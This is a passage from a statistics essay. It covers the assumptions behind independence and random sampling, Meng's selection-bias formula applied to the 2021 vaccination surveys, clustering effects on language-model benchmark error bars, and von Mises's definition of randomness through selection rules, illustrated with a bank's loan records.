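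"Deductively" is slightly too strong a word for what a lottery provides. To get from "these picks don't influence each other" to the product rule, we need a principle that connects causes with probabilities, and the generator must also favor no loan over any other. Greenland's answer is that people can directly observe whether the mechanism stays the same. That is still an empirical claim, but it is about a device that someone can inspect, so it is far easier to support than a claim about the economy.

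### Counting what independence assumes

For $N$ yes-or-no variables there are $2^N$ possible combinations of results. A joint distribution gives each combination a probability, and because these add up to 1, it takes $2^N - 1$ numbers to specify them all. If the variables are independent, $N$ numbers are enough, namely the probability of "yes" for each variable. So independence imposes

$$2^N - N - 1$$

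constraints. For ten loans that is 1,013. Requiring all ten to have the same probability adds another 9, which leaves a single free number. An analyst who checks every pair of loans for correlation has checked 45 of the 1,013 constraints. For 2,000 loans, the number of constraints has more than 600 digits.

Greenland makes a similar argument by counting the constraints that exchangeability imposes. He gets $N! - 1$, one for each way of reordering the data. This is too many, because repeatedly swapping neighbors produces every reordering, so most of his constraints follow from a few of the others. For yes-or-no data, exchangeability also imposes $2^N - N - 1$ constraints. That is still far more than the number of observations, so he is right that the data alone could never contain enough information to support the assumption.

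The bank doesn't need all of these constraints to hold. For example, the variance of its average depends only on the individual variances and the correlations between pairs. An assumption also isn't implausible just because it imposes a huge number of constraints, since a single physical fact, such as random sampling, can imply them all.

### Why roulette wheels behave so regularly

The push a roulette wheel gets determines where it stops, yet red and black come up about equally often for croupiers with very different habits. Henri Poincaré explained this around 1900 with what became known as the *method of arbitrary functions*.

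Take a wheel with 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, and let $x$ be the distance it travels, measured in turns. As $x$ increases, the result switches color every 1/36 of a turn. Suppose a curve $p(x)$ describes how likely each distance is, and that it rises to a single peak of height $p_{\max}$ and then falls. Each red strip under the curve has a black strip next to it, and because the curve barely changes over 1/36 of a turn, the two strips have nearly the same area. The differences between the strips can't add up to more than the curve's total rise and fall, $2p_{\max}$, times the width of a sector:

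$$\left|\Pr(\text{red}) - \Pr(\text{black})\right| \le \frac{2\,p_{\max}}{36}.$$

For a bell curve with a standard deviation of one turn, $p_{\max}$ is about 0.4, so the probability of red is between 48.9% and 51.1%. Another smooth curve would give nearly the same answer, which is why the functions are called "arbitrary". This happens because the same proportion of pushes lead to red within any small range of pushes. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls this property of the wheel *microconstancy*.

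The same reasoning explains why successive spins are nearly independent. If we plot the distances of two successive spins as a point on a plane, the four color combinations form a fine checkerboard in which each covers a quarter of any small region. Any smooth joint distribution of the distances therefore gives two reds a probability close to 1/4, even if the croupier's pushes are correlated, so that a hard push tends to follow a hard push.

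The explanation still assumes that the initial pushes have a probability distribution and that it is smooth on the scale of a sector. A croupier who could control the distance to within a hundredth of a turn would violate this assumption, and so would a gambler with better information. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, mention that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon beat casinos at roulette with hand-made devices. Someone could replace the distribution with the actual frequencies of pushes, but would then have to assume that future pushes will be spread out just as smoothly. So the method doesn't derive probability from mechanics alone. It replaces a precise assumption (independent spins with equal chances) with a much vaguer one that is easier to believe.

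Software random number generators work in a similar way. They compute their output from a starting number, the seed, and a small change in the seed changes the whole output. The bank has to assume that nobody chose the seed for its effect on the results. An analyst who tries a hundred seeds and keeps the sample with the lowest error rate has broken that assumption, even though the generator works correctly.

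We have no comparable reason to expect loans to behave like a roulette wheel. A slightly different push changes the wheel's result from red to black, but a slightly deeper recession moves many loans towards default together rather than reshuffling which ones default. Even Höltgen and Williamson, who want to stop using data-generating distributions for social data, accept them as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random number generators.

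### How selection produces error

Without a lottery to select the cases, the bank needs to know how much error uneven selection can cause. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula. It applies to a finite population of $N$ cases, where case $j$ has the value $x_j$, and $R_j$ is 1 if the case is in the data and 0 otherwise. The data contain $n$ cases, a fraction $f = n/N$ of the population.

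The sample mean is the sum of all the products $R_j x_j$, divided by $n$. That is the same as the population average of $R_j x_j$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population mean $\bar{x}_N$ from the sample mean $\bar{x}_n$ gives

$$\bar{x}_n - \bar{x}_N = \frac{\text{average}(Rx) - f\,\bar{x}_N}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, x)}{f},$$

because $f$ is the average of $R$, and a covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. A covariance is also the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so with $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $x$,

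$$\bar{x}_n - \bar{x}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Meng's formula is arithmetic and doesn't assume that anything is random. Suppose two of ten loans default, and the data contain five of the loans that didn't. The sample mean is 0 and the population mean is 0.2. The correlation between inclusion and default is −0.5, the square root is 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so the formula gives −0.2, which is the sample mean minus the population mean. Höltgen and Williamson apply the same formula to the errors of a predictive model, but their version has the wrong sign because they subtract the sample mean from the population mean without changing the sign on the other side.

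For the bank, let $x$ be 1 when the model gets a loan wrong, and suppose the true error rate in the archive is 8%. Then $\sigma$ is about 0.27 and the square root is about 22.3. A correlation of −0.005 lowers the observed error rate to 5%, a difference equal to the 3-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With random sampling, the expected value of $\rho^2$ is $1/(N-1)$, so the correlation is typically around 0.001 in size, and the observed error rate is typically off by about 0.6 percentage points.

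A correlation of 0.005 is large enough to matter here. It means that loans the model gets wrong are about 40% less likely to be in the test than the others. The correlation looks tiny because only one loan in 500 is in the test. Anyone using Meng's formula should convert the correlation into chances of inclusion before deciding whether it is plausible.

Meng concludes that, if the correlation stays fixed, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the *population* size. Collecting more data doesn't fix this unless the data cover nearly the whole population. Meng also concludes that an analyst can't estimate the correlation from the data alone, because $R$ is 1 for every case in them. If this were possible, the analyst could use the formula to calculate the exact error and subtract it.

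### A survey with 250,000 responses a week

Researchers could calculate this correlation for some very large surveys in 2021, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared those counts with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, got about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14 points.

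There were about 255 million adults in the population, so the square root in Meng's formula is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable is close to 0.5 when the rate is anywhere near one half, as it was that spring. The correlation between being vaccinated and being in the data was therefore

$$\rho = \frac{0.17}{32 \times 0.5} \approx 0.011,$$

which is about 170 times the typical size under random sampling. If selection explains all of the error, vaccinated adults were about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to be in the data.

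A simple random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, which is 17 percentage points when $m$ is about 9. Bradley and colleagues, who also accounted for the survey's weights, estimated an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021. If the 250,000 responses were treated as independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of less than 0.3 percentage points.

The Facebook survey did use a lottery, inviting a new random sample of Facebook's active users every day, but adults who weren't active users could not be selected, and those selected could ignore the invitation. The third survey, a panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios, had only about 1,000 responses per wave. Ipsos recruited its members by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. The panel's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11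 waves, though its estimate was about 4 percentage points too high by mid-May.

Weighting helped less than careful recruitment. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree and did not weight by education. Household Pulse weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also took one wave of the Ipsos data from March and reweighted it using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at that time. Small surveys were not always accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure.

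*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that it overestimated vaccination but argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) adds that such surveys can still help to track relative changes. This is right in principle, since a constant bias would cancel out when comparing two months, and Meng himself says data quality depends on the question. But the survey's bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also got the rate of increase wrong. Its ranking of the states was poor in March (a rank correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's) but much better in May (0.78). A survey's supporters therefore need separate evidence for each use.

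### Scraped training text

Crawlers gather training text for language models by following links, some site owners block them, and developers filter the results. This process does not draw texts at random from a list of all text. Each step can favor some texts over others, and there is usually no equivalent of the CDC count to measure the effect. It is also unclear whether the population is everything on the web or whatever users will type into the finished model, which is very different.

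Copies are a separate problem. Imagine a developer who tests a model on 10,000 held-out web pages, of which 9,500 are all different and 500 carry the same news agency story. The model gets the same score on all 500, so whatever luck is involved in that one story counts 500 times. If the widely copied story could just as easily have been another one, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{9{,}500 + 500^2}{10{,}000^2}\,\sigma^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{385}.$$

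The 10,000 pages provide as much information as 385 independent ones, although 95% of them are unique.

Deleting 499 of the copies restores most of the precision, but the average is then over distinct texts instead of pages, and a developer who cares about how often people encounter a text may want the copies to count. Pages from the same forum or author are harder to handle because they are similar but not identical, so a search for duplicates won't find them. If related pages end up in both the training and test data, the test partly measures how well the model remembers its training data. A developer who knows the sources can prevent this by keeping all the pages from each source on one side of the split.

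### Benchmark questions that come in groups

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare language models, have the same problem, but it is easier to measure. If questions come in groups of $m$, the variance of the average score grows by the factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$, as it did for the loans from a single year, with each group corresponding to a year. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two scores in the same group; earlier, it was the correlation between inclusion and outcome. Survey statisticians call this factor the *design effect*, and the error margin widens by its square root.

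Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used Anthropic's models on three benchmarks to measure how much the standard error grows when related questions are treated as groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,030 independent questions. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each translated into several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

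*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that error bars can be far too narrow when the test questions come from only a few sources. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each grade-school math problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small math model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.65 percentage points with 100 templates, and 9.24 points with 10 templates and 10 variants of each. The usual error bars, which treat the problems as independent, stayed at about 7 points in both cases. They contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with 10.

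The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real problems in 12 software repositories. The typical correlation between two tasks from the same repository is about 0.03, compared with 0.74 between two variants of one template. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

| Benchmark | What grouped questions share | How many times wider the margin becomes | Source |
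|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 3.05 | Miller |
| MGSM | a problem, in different languages | 1.88 | Miller |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 1.10 | Miller |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates instead of 100 | a template | 3.5 | Qiu |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2 repositories instead of a random mix | a repository | 1.25 | Qiu |

These figures depend on the models as well as the questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of similarly ranked models on MMLU-Pro, with the questions grouped into 14 subjects. The median design effect was 1.88, which widens the margin of error by a factor of about 1.4. For one pair, the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects, so the design effect was 31.5, which widens the margin by a factor of 5.6.

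Whether that correction is appropriate depends on how the questions were chosen for the benchmark. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the sampling mechanism determines whether to correct for clustering, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to justify it. Qiu illustrates this with MATH-500, a set of math problems that he divided into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each draw took all the problems from 12 of the combinations, the usual intervals were far too narrow. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they contained the true score 99% of the time, even though problems within a combination were just as similar as before. So the design effect of 31.5 applies to MMLU-Pro if its 14 subjects are a sample from a larger set, but overstates the uncertainty if the benchmark is meant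 to cover only those 14.

Counting each group as a single question is also a mistake. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts automatically by text similarity and takes the number of groups as the effective number of independent samples. This is useful when nobody has recorded the sources, but the number is right only if all the scores within each group are identical. In DROP, the questions about 588 passages were equivalent to considerably more than 588 independent questions.

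When a benchmark's questions come from very few sources, its data alone aren't enough to estimate the uncertainty in a score. One standard method is to resample whole groups of questions and see how much the score varies. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, intervals from this method never contained the true score, because there was no second repository to compare with. Qiu got much better results by estimating the correlation within groups from other data and widening the usual intervals to match. For SWE-bench, the estimate came from earlier evaluations of other systems, and the widened intervals contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time. For GSM-Symbolic, it came from the same model's answers to variants of 15 other problems, and the widened intervals for single-attempt scores contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

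Even then, shared sources are easy to miss. Qiu first used different templates to estimate the correlation and to check it, but then found that many templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original problems. Of roughly 35 original problems in the first group, between 28 and 37, depending on the split, also appeared in the second. Separating the templates by original problem barely changed the single-attempt results, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

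### The population behind a benchmark

An error bar has to refer to some population, and Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things that a score might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

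For benchmark accuracy, $n$ equals $N$ and Meng's formula gives a selection error of zero. The only uncertainty left comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another attempt. A claim about benchmark accuracy is therefore modest but fully supported by the evidence. People usually want to know generalized accuracy, and estimating that requires the questions to be something like a random sample.

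Machine-learning data are seldom independent samples from a distribution. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling to choose at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used it to choose all of them. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also give an example of how selection can distort a score. AIME, a mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

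In Meng's terms, inclusion in the benchmark is correlated with success. Clustered standard errors don't correct for this, since they only describe how much the score would vary if someone chose other groups of questions in the same way. If the population is hypothetical, nobody can say how large the correlation is, because nobody can list the questions that were left out. A benchmark author can avoid this by first writing down a large pool of questions and then drawing from it at random. The error bar then describes uncertainty about the score on the whole pool, but not on questions outside it.

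### Questions to ask of a data set

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Which cases is the claim about? If it is only about the cases in the data, an average over them is exact apart from errors of measurement, and no assumption about sampling is necessary. If it is about other cases too, someone should be able to describe them well enough to say whether a given case belongs.

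2. Did a lottery or random number generator choose the data from a list of those cases? If so, and if it gave every case the same chance, the usual margins hold for that list, however the cases on it are related.

3. Did the device pick single cases or whole groups? If it picked passages, households or repositories, the analyst should calculate the margin from the groups. With only a handful of groups, she needs to take the correlation from other data.

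4. Did any of the chosen cases go missing afterwards? If 100 of 2,000 loans have no recorded outcome, counting them all as errors and then all as successes gives two error rates 5 points apart. That range is safe whatever the reason for the gaps. If most of the chosen people never replied, the range will be too wide to be of use, and the lottery no longer justifies a margin.

5. If there was no lottery, what could have affected both inclusion and the outcome? If the data record those factors, and their distribution in the population is known, reweighting can correct for them, on the assumption that nothing else matters. If they are unrecorded, the analyst can use Meng's formula to work out how uneven the selection would have to be to change her conclusion, then ask people who know the data whether that is plausible.

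6. Is there a reliable outside figure for anything the data also measure? A large discrepancy, like the one with the CDC's count, shows that the data are unrepresentative. A close match is reassuring for that quantity, but not necessarily for others.

7. Do the cases of interest include future ones? Then even a perfect lottery supports a margin only for the past. Extending it to next year's loans takes a separate argument that lending criteria, customers and the economy will stay similar enough, and the bank should state that argument next to the margin.

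## Defining randomness by selecting subsequences

A bank that used no lottery can still list its loans in order and count the defaults. In 1919 Richard von Mises built a theory of probability on sequences like this. His slogan was "first the collective, then the probability". A *collective* is a sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions, and a probability is the frequency of an outcome within a collective. Because the theory defines probability this way, it doesn't need to assume that the data were drawn from an unknown distribution.

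Von Mises wanted an empirical science of repeated events, comparable to mechanics. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 address, he refuses to give a probability that Napoleon was a historical person, because that question doesn't belong to any series of repeated observations. For the same reason, a single loan has no probability of default of its own. *Roots of Randomness*, a detailed defence of von Mises's theory, gives the example of a woman who may die at 40. Her death at that age has one probability in the collective of female heavy smokers and another in the collective of sports car drivers, and neither is a probability for her as an individual.

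### Two conditions on a sequence

Let $x_i$ be 1 if loan $i$ defaults and 0 if the borrower repays, and imagine that the sequence of loans never ends. The first condition is that the proportion of defaults settles down to a limit:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \cdots + x_n}{n} = p.$$

Some sequences have no such limit. If one default is followed by two repaid loans, then four defaults, eight repaid loans and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the proportion of defaults swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

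The second condition concerns *selection rules*. A selection rule goes through the sequence and decides at each place whether to pick it. It may use the number of the place and all the earlier outcomes, but not the outcome at the place itself or any later one. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the rule picks place $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For every admissible rule that picks infinitely many places, the outcomes it picks must have the same limiting frequency as the whole sequence:

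$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{s_1 x_1 + \cdots + s_n x_n}{s_1 + \cdots + s_n} = p.$$

Von Mises took this condition from gambling. Someone who bets only on prime-numbered tosses, or only after nine heads in a row, is using a selection rule. Long experience in casinos suggests that no such rule changes the proportion of wins. He compared this to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, which physicists accept as a general fact of experience.

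The sequence 010101... meets the first condition, with $p = 1/2$, but fails the second. A rule that picks the even places selects only ones, as does a rule that picks every place after a 0.

The second condition also replaces the assumption of independence. We can group the loans into pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The condition applies to the rule that picks the odd places, so the first loan defaults in a proportion $p$ of all pairs. It also applies to the rule that picks an even place only when the loan just before it defaulted, so the second loan defaults in a proportion $p$ of the pairs whose first loan defaulted. Both loans therefore default in a proportion $p \times p$ of all pairs. If 10% of loans default, both loans default in 1% of pairs.

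*Roots of Randomness* also argues the converse. If probabilities are limiting frequencies and the product rule holds for pairs, then the selection rules in the argument can't change the frequency. Anyone who interprets the i.i.d. assumption as a claim about frequencies is therefore assuming that many selection rules leave the sequence's frequencies unchanged.

### Independence between two sequences

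Now let $y_i$ be 1 if loan $i$ came from the bank's central branch and 0 otherwise. In von Mises's theory, defaults are independent of the branch if picking out the branch's loans leaves the default rate unchanged:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{x_1 y_1 + \cdots + x_n y_n}{y_1 + \cdots + y_n} = p.$$

This is the second condition, with the branch as the selection rule. The full definition in *Roots of Randomness* also requires the rate to stay the same when someone applies further admissible rules before and after picking out the branch. Two sequences can each be a collective without being independent of each other. Von Mises can prove the product rule for two tosses of one coin, but he has to assume it for two different coins, because the coins might be tied together with string. Kolmogorov's theory postulates the product rule in both cases.

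Derr and Williamson prove that this definition agrees with the product rule under mild conditions. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any $n$:

$$\frac{\text{defaults at the branch}}{n} = \frac{\text{defaults at the branch}}{\text{loans at the branch}} \times \frac{\text{loans at the branch}}{n}.$$

Suppose the branch makes a proportion $q$ of all loans in the long run. If its default rate tends to $p$, the right-hand side tends to $p \times q$, which is the product rule for frequencies. Conversely, if the left-hand side tends to $p \times q$ and $q$ is greater than zero, dividing by $q$ shows that the branch's default rate tends to $p$. For example, if the branch makes 20% of all loans and its default rate is 10%, then 2% of all loans are defaults at that branch.

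The conditions matter because the product rule can allow a pattern that von Mises's definition rules out. A rule that picks the places 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on picks infinitely many places, but they become so rare that their limiting frequency is zero. If every loan at those places defaulted, the product rule would still hold, because both sides would be zero.

The definition keeps at least one oddity of the standard one. On the loaded die that shows only the faces 1 to 4, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" are independent in von Mises's sense as well, even though they share a face. But he adds a clear meaning for the probabilities. They are proportions in a long series of throws, so someone investigating independence knows what to count.

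### Independence across attributes and between cases

Derr and Williamson use a penguin colony to contrast this kind of independence with the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose a researcher records each penguin's sex and whether it has penguin flu. In von Mises's theory, flu is random with respect to sex if it is as common among females as in the whole colony. This is a relation between two attributes of the same penguins. The i.i.d. assumption concerns only flu. It gives each penguin its own random variable for flu and takes these variables to be independent of one another.

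Either kind of independence can hold without the other. If flu spreads between neighbors but affects males and females equally, infection is random with respect to sex, but the penguins are not independent of one another. If flu isn't contagious but males are twice as likely to get it, the penguins can be i.i.d. even though infection depends on sex.

A lender can predict defaults only if they depend on attributes such as income. Loans can still be i.i.d. when rich and poor borrowers default at different rates, as long as each data point includes the borrower's income.

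Von Mises's selection rules also cover some dependence between cases, because they may use earlier outcomes. For example, selecting every loan that comes right after a default will detect clustered defaults. Derr and Williamson use narrower rules, which fix the selected positions before anyone sees the outcomes. These rules suit attributes like sex or branch, but they exclude a rule that von Mises needs to prove the product rule for consecutive outcomes.

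### Which rules to allow

Von Mises didn't define precisely which rules are admissible, and critics soon argued that his theory contradicts itself. Erich Kamke's version starts with any collective in which some loans default and others don't. One of the infinite lists of places contains exactly the places where a default occurs. The rule "pick the places on this list" selects only defaults, so the sequence isn't a collective. If every rule were admissible, only trivial sequences would be collectives, such as one in which every loan defaults.

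Von Mises replied that selecting from this list uses the outcomes that the selection is supposed to ignore. In Kamke's argument, the list is a mathematical object that exists whether or not anyone has looked at the loans. *Roots of Randomness* sides with von Mises and argues that admissibility is a relation between a rule and a particular sequence, not a property of a list of numbers. The places 3, 17 and 40 are a fair selection if they came from a calendar, but not if someone copied them from the list of defaults. This defends von Mises's idea but doesn't provide a definition that a mathematician could use in a proof.

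Abraham Wald settled the question of consistency in the 1930s. He showed that for any $p$ and any *countable* set of selection rules (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), infinitely many sequences with limiting frequency $p$ survive all of the rules. One proof uses Kolmogorov's theory. If someone forever tosses a coin that has probability $p$ of landing heads, any single rule has probability zero of picking infinitely many tosses whose frequency of heads doesn't converge to $p$. Countably many zeros add up to zero, so with probability one the tosses survive every rule. Kamke's argument doesn't contradict Wald's theorem because it uses the set of all possible lists, which isn't countable.

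Wald's theorem doesn't determine which countable set of rules to use. According to Tadaki (2016), in *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness*, von Mises saw no canonical choice but was satisfied with the theorem because any particular calculation needs only a few rules. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed admitting every rule that a computer program could carry out. There are only countably many programs, so Wald's theorem guarantees that random sequences exist in Church's sense. But Jean Ville had already shown that, for any countable set of rules, a gambler who varies the stakes can still profit from some sequences that count as random.

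Church's test is much stricter than checking for simple patterns. Joining all the strings of 0s and 1s in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, ...) gives a sequence in which half the digits are 1s, and selecting only the digits that follow a particular string leaves that frequency unchanged. But a program can calculate each digit in advance and select only the 1s, so the sequence fails Church's test. For the same reason, no program can produce a sequence that passes unless the limiting frequency of 1s is 0 or 1.

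Computability is a less useful criterion for data analysis than it looks. *Roots of Randomness* points out that the tosses of a second coin should count as an admissible way to pick tosses of the first, although no program computes them. On this view, the criterion should be whether the process that makes the selection is physically independent of the process that produces the outcomes. Likewise, an analyst of the bank's loans needs to know whether the bank assigned them to branches without knowing how they would turn out, not whether a program could work out a loan's branch from its number.

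### Infinite sequences and finite records

Every real data set is finite, and a limit doesn't restrict any finite part of a sequence. Vitányi observes in *Randomness* that the frequencies in a long run may seem to converge but could still start to swing if the run continued. The bank's 10,000 loans are therefore compatible with any limiting frequency, or with the frequency having no limit.

Von Mises answers that geometry also relies on infinite objects. Real straight lines are finite, but geometry needs infinite ones to define parallels. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, makes a similar defence, noting that physicists use infinite quantities all the time. In his example, repeated measurements of a magnetic field give 0.5 tesla and then suddenly 0.7. Physicists would look for a change in the conditions or a faulty instrument rather than conclude that the field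 never had a definite strength. Vervoort proposes replacing the limit with a probability that holds to a stated precision, which more trials can improve.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that infinite collectives don't exist. It is less helpful to a bank, which can't rerun last year's economy, than to a physicist, who can restore the original conditions and measure again. It also leaves open how many loans are enough. According to the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, whose argument Vitányi recounts, any answer makes the definition of probability circular, because after a given number of trials the frequency will only *probably* be close to its limit.

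Von Mises can partly solve this problem, because his theory can express "probably" as another frequency. If we divide the endless sequence of loans into blocks of 2,000, his two conditions imply the product rule within blocks, by the same reasoning as for pairs, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them. Over the long run, at most 5% of the blocks have a default rate that differs from $p$ by more than about 3 percentage points. The inequality is now about proportions of blocks and contains no unexplained probability. But the bank has only a few blocks, and it still has to assume that its own block isn't one of the exceptions. Other theories use Cournot's principle for this step.

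### How much of the circle remains

Von Mises removes the circularity from the definitions. He defines probability by counting outcomes in a sequence, then defines independence by counting outcomes in parts of that sequence. Neither definition requires a distribution that exists before the data. Wald's existence proof can use Kolmogorov's probabilities without making the definitions circular again, because it only shows that von Mises's conditions don't contradict each other.

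The bank still has to assume that its loans are the beginning of a collective, which no finite record can establish. Von Mises considered this kind of assumption an empirical generalisation, like a law of physics. He had centuries of evidence for coins and dice, but nobody has comparable evidence that default rates stay the same from one decade to the next.

Still, the definition turns one broad assumption into many separate claims that a bank can check, each with its own selection rule. These checks are useful only if the bank chooses the rules before it sees the data. Someone who has already seen the sequence 010101... could choose only the rules "pick every place" and "pick every third place". Both give a frequency of 1/2, so the sequence is random with respect to those two rules. Choosing rules afterwards can also make a good sequence fail, as Kamke's list shows.

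This requirement seems too strict in some cases. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, describes a country in which the ruling party wins just over 99% of the vote in 30 elections in a row. In every second election, the third digit of its share matches the corresponding digit of $\pi$. Nobody would have thought of that rule beforehand, but people would be right to suspect fraud. Gács answers that simple patterns are rare, so one could in effect list them all in advance. If the digits were evenly spread and independent, 15 matches would have a probability of $10^{-15}$. Even with a billion patterns this simple, the probability that any of them would fit so well is at most one in a million. An analyst who finds a pattern by searching therefore has to count all the patterns that would have impressed her as much. The matches with $\pi$ would still suggest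 fraud after such a count, but a slightly high default rate in one of 500 groups of borrowers would mean very little.

### Randomness relative to a purpose

Derr and Williamson conclude that randomness is always relative to a set of selection rules, and that the problem should determine the set. They reject the idea that any one definition, such as Church's or the i.i.d. assumption, is correct for all purposes. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its branches apply the same lending standards can compare the branches without checking whether defaults depend on the digits of the loan number.

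Derr and Williamson are right that a smaller claim is easier to support, but it also supports fewer conclusions. The margin for blocks of 2,000 loans relies on the product rule for all 2,000 outcomes in a block, and therefore on a huge number of selection rules. A sequence that passes half a dozen comparisons may still fail under most of those rules. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the i.i.d. assumption and some definitions based on computability yield convergence results that can guarantee a low estimation error in the long run. Anyone who drops the stronger assumption also loses those guarantees, unless another argument replaces them.

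The same mathematics appears in research on fairness. One common criterion requires a model to approve the same proportion of applicants in every sensitive group, such as men and women. If each group is treated as a selection rule, selecting a group doesn't change the frequency of approvals, so the approvals are random with respect to the groups. A second criterion compares approvals only among people with the same true outcome, and a third compares true outcomes only among people with the same prediction. Derr and Williamson write, "Randomness is fairness. Fairness is randomness." They infer that choosing the selection rules is partly an ethical decision. They also infer from Kamke's argument that, except in trivial cases, no data could be fair to all conceivable groups. The equivalence follows directly from the definitions, and they admit that it covers only a very reduced notion of fairness.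 It still shows that whether data counts as random depends on which groups are chosen, so calling data random is no more neutral than that choice.

### Selection rules for a bank's loans

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 past loans defaulted, a rate of 10%. Before looking at any other figures, the bank writes down a list of rules for selecting loans. Some rules use the date, some use the branch or the borrower's income, and one uses the previous loan's outcome. The bank then calculates the default rate among the loans each rule selects. The numbers in this table are invented.

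| Selection rule | Loans picked | Defaults | Default rate | Typical chance difference from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted in any December | 800 | 83 | 10.4% | 1.0 points |
| Granted in the last six months of the record | 2,500 | 325 | 13.0% | 0.5 points |
| Granted by the central branch | 2,000 | 204 | 10.2% | 0.6 points |
| Borrower in the lowest quarter of incomes | 2,500 | 450 | 18.0% | 0.5 points |
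| Next loan after a default | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | 0.9 points |

Von Mises's definition concerns limits, so it doesn't specify how close two rates must be in a finite record. The last column therefore gives a separate standard, the typical difference if the 1,000 defaults were spread at random over the 10,000 loans. By that standard, the rates for December, the central branch and loans after a default all agree with the overall rate.

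The 13% default rate among recent loans suggests that the whole record is not the beginning of a single collective, in which case 10% is a poor guide to next year's rate. The 18% rate among low-income borrowers is less worrying. It shows that income helps to predict default, which a model can use, and von Mises would treat low-income loans as a collective with its own probability.

Combining these two rules can help explain the warning. Outside the lowest income group, 550 of 7,500 loans defaulted, or 7.3%. If about 53% of the recent borrowers came from the lowest group, that change in mix would explain the whole rise to 13%, even with no change in the default rate within each group. So the bank should compare recent and older loans again within each income group. If the rates match, its customers have changed, but the relation between income and default may not have. If they differ, a model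 that learned this relation from the older loans is probably out of date.

The bank can do the same with its model's errors instead of defaults. If the model is wrong about 8% of all loans but 14% of loans to low-income borrowers, 8% may be an accurate overall average, but the bank shouldn't quote it for low-income borrowers.

Matching default rates are evidence only about the groups the bank compared. Suppose two equally large branches each make half their loans in summer and half in winter. At the first, 5% of summer loans and 15% of winter loans default, and at the second the rates are reversed. Each branch and each season then has a default rate of 10%, so selecting loans by branch or by season alone reveals no difference, but selecting by both does. Matching rates in small groups are also weak evidence. Among 50 loans, chance typically moves the default rate by about 4 percentage points,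 so the bank could easily miss a real difference of that size.

No list of selection rules can make up for cases missing from the record, such as applicants the bank turned down or borrowers in different economic conditions. If all 10,000 loans came from one good economic year, von Mises could accept them as the start of a collective, but loans from the next recession would belong to a different collective.

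## Defining randomness by betting

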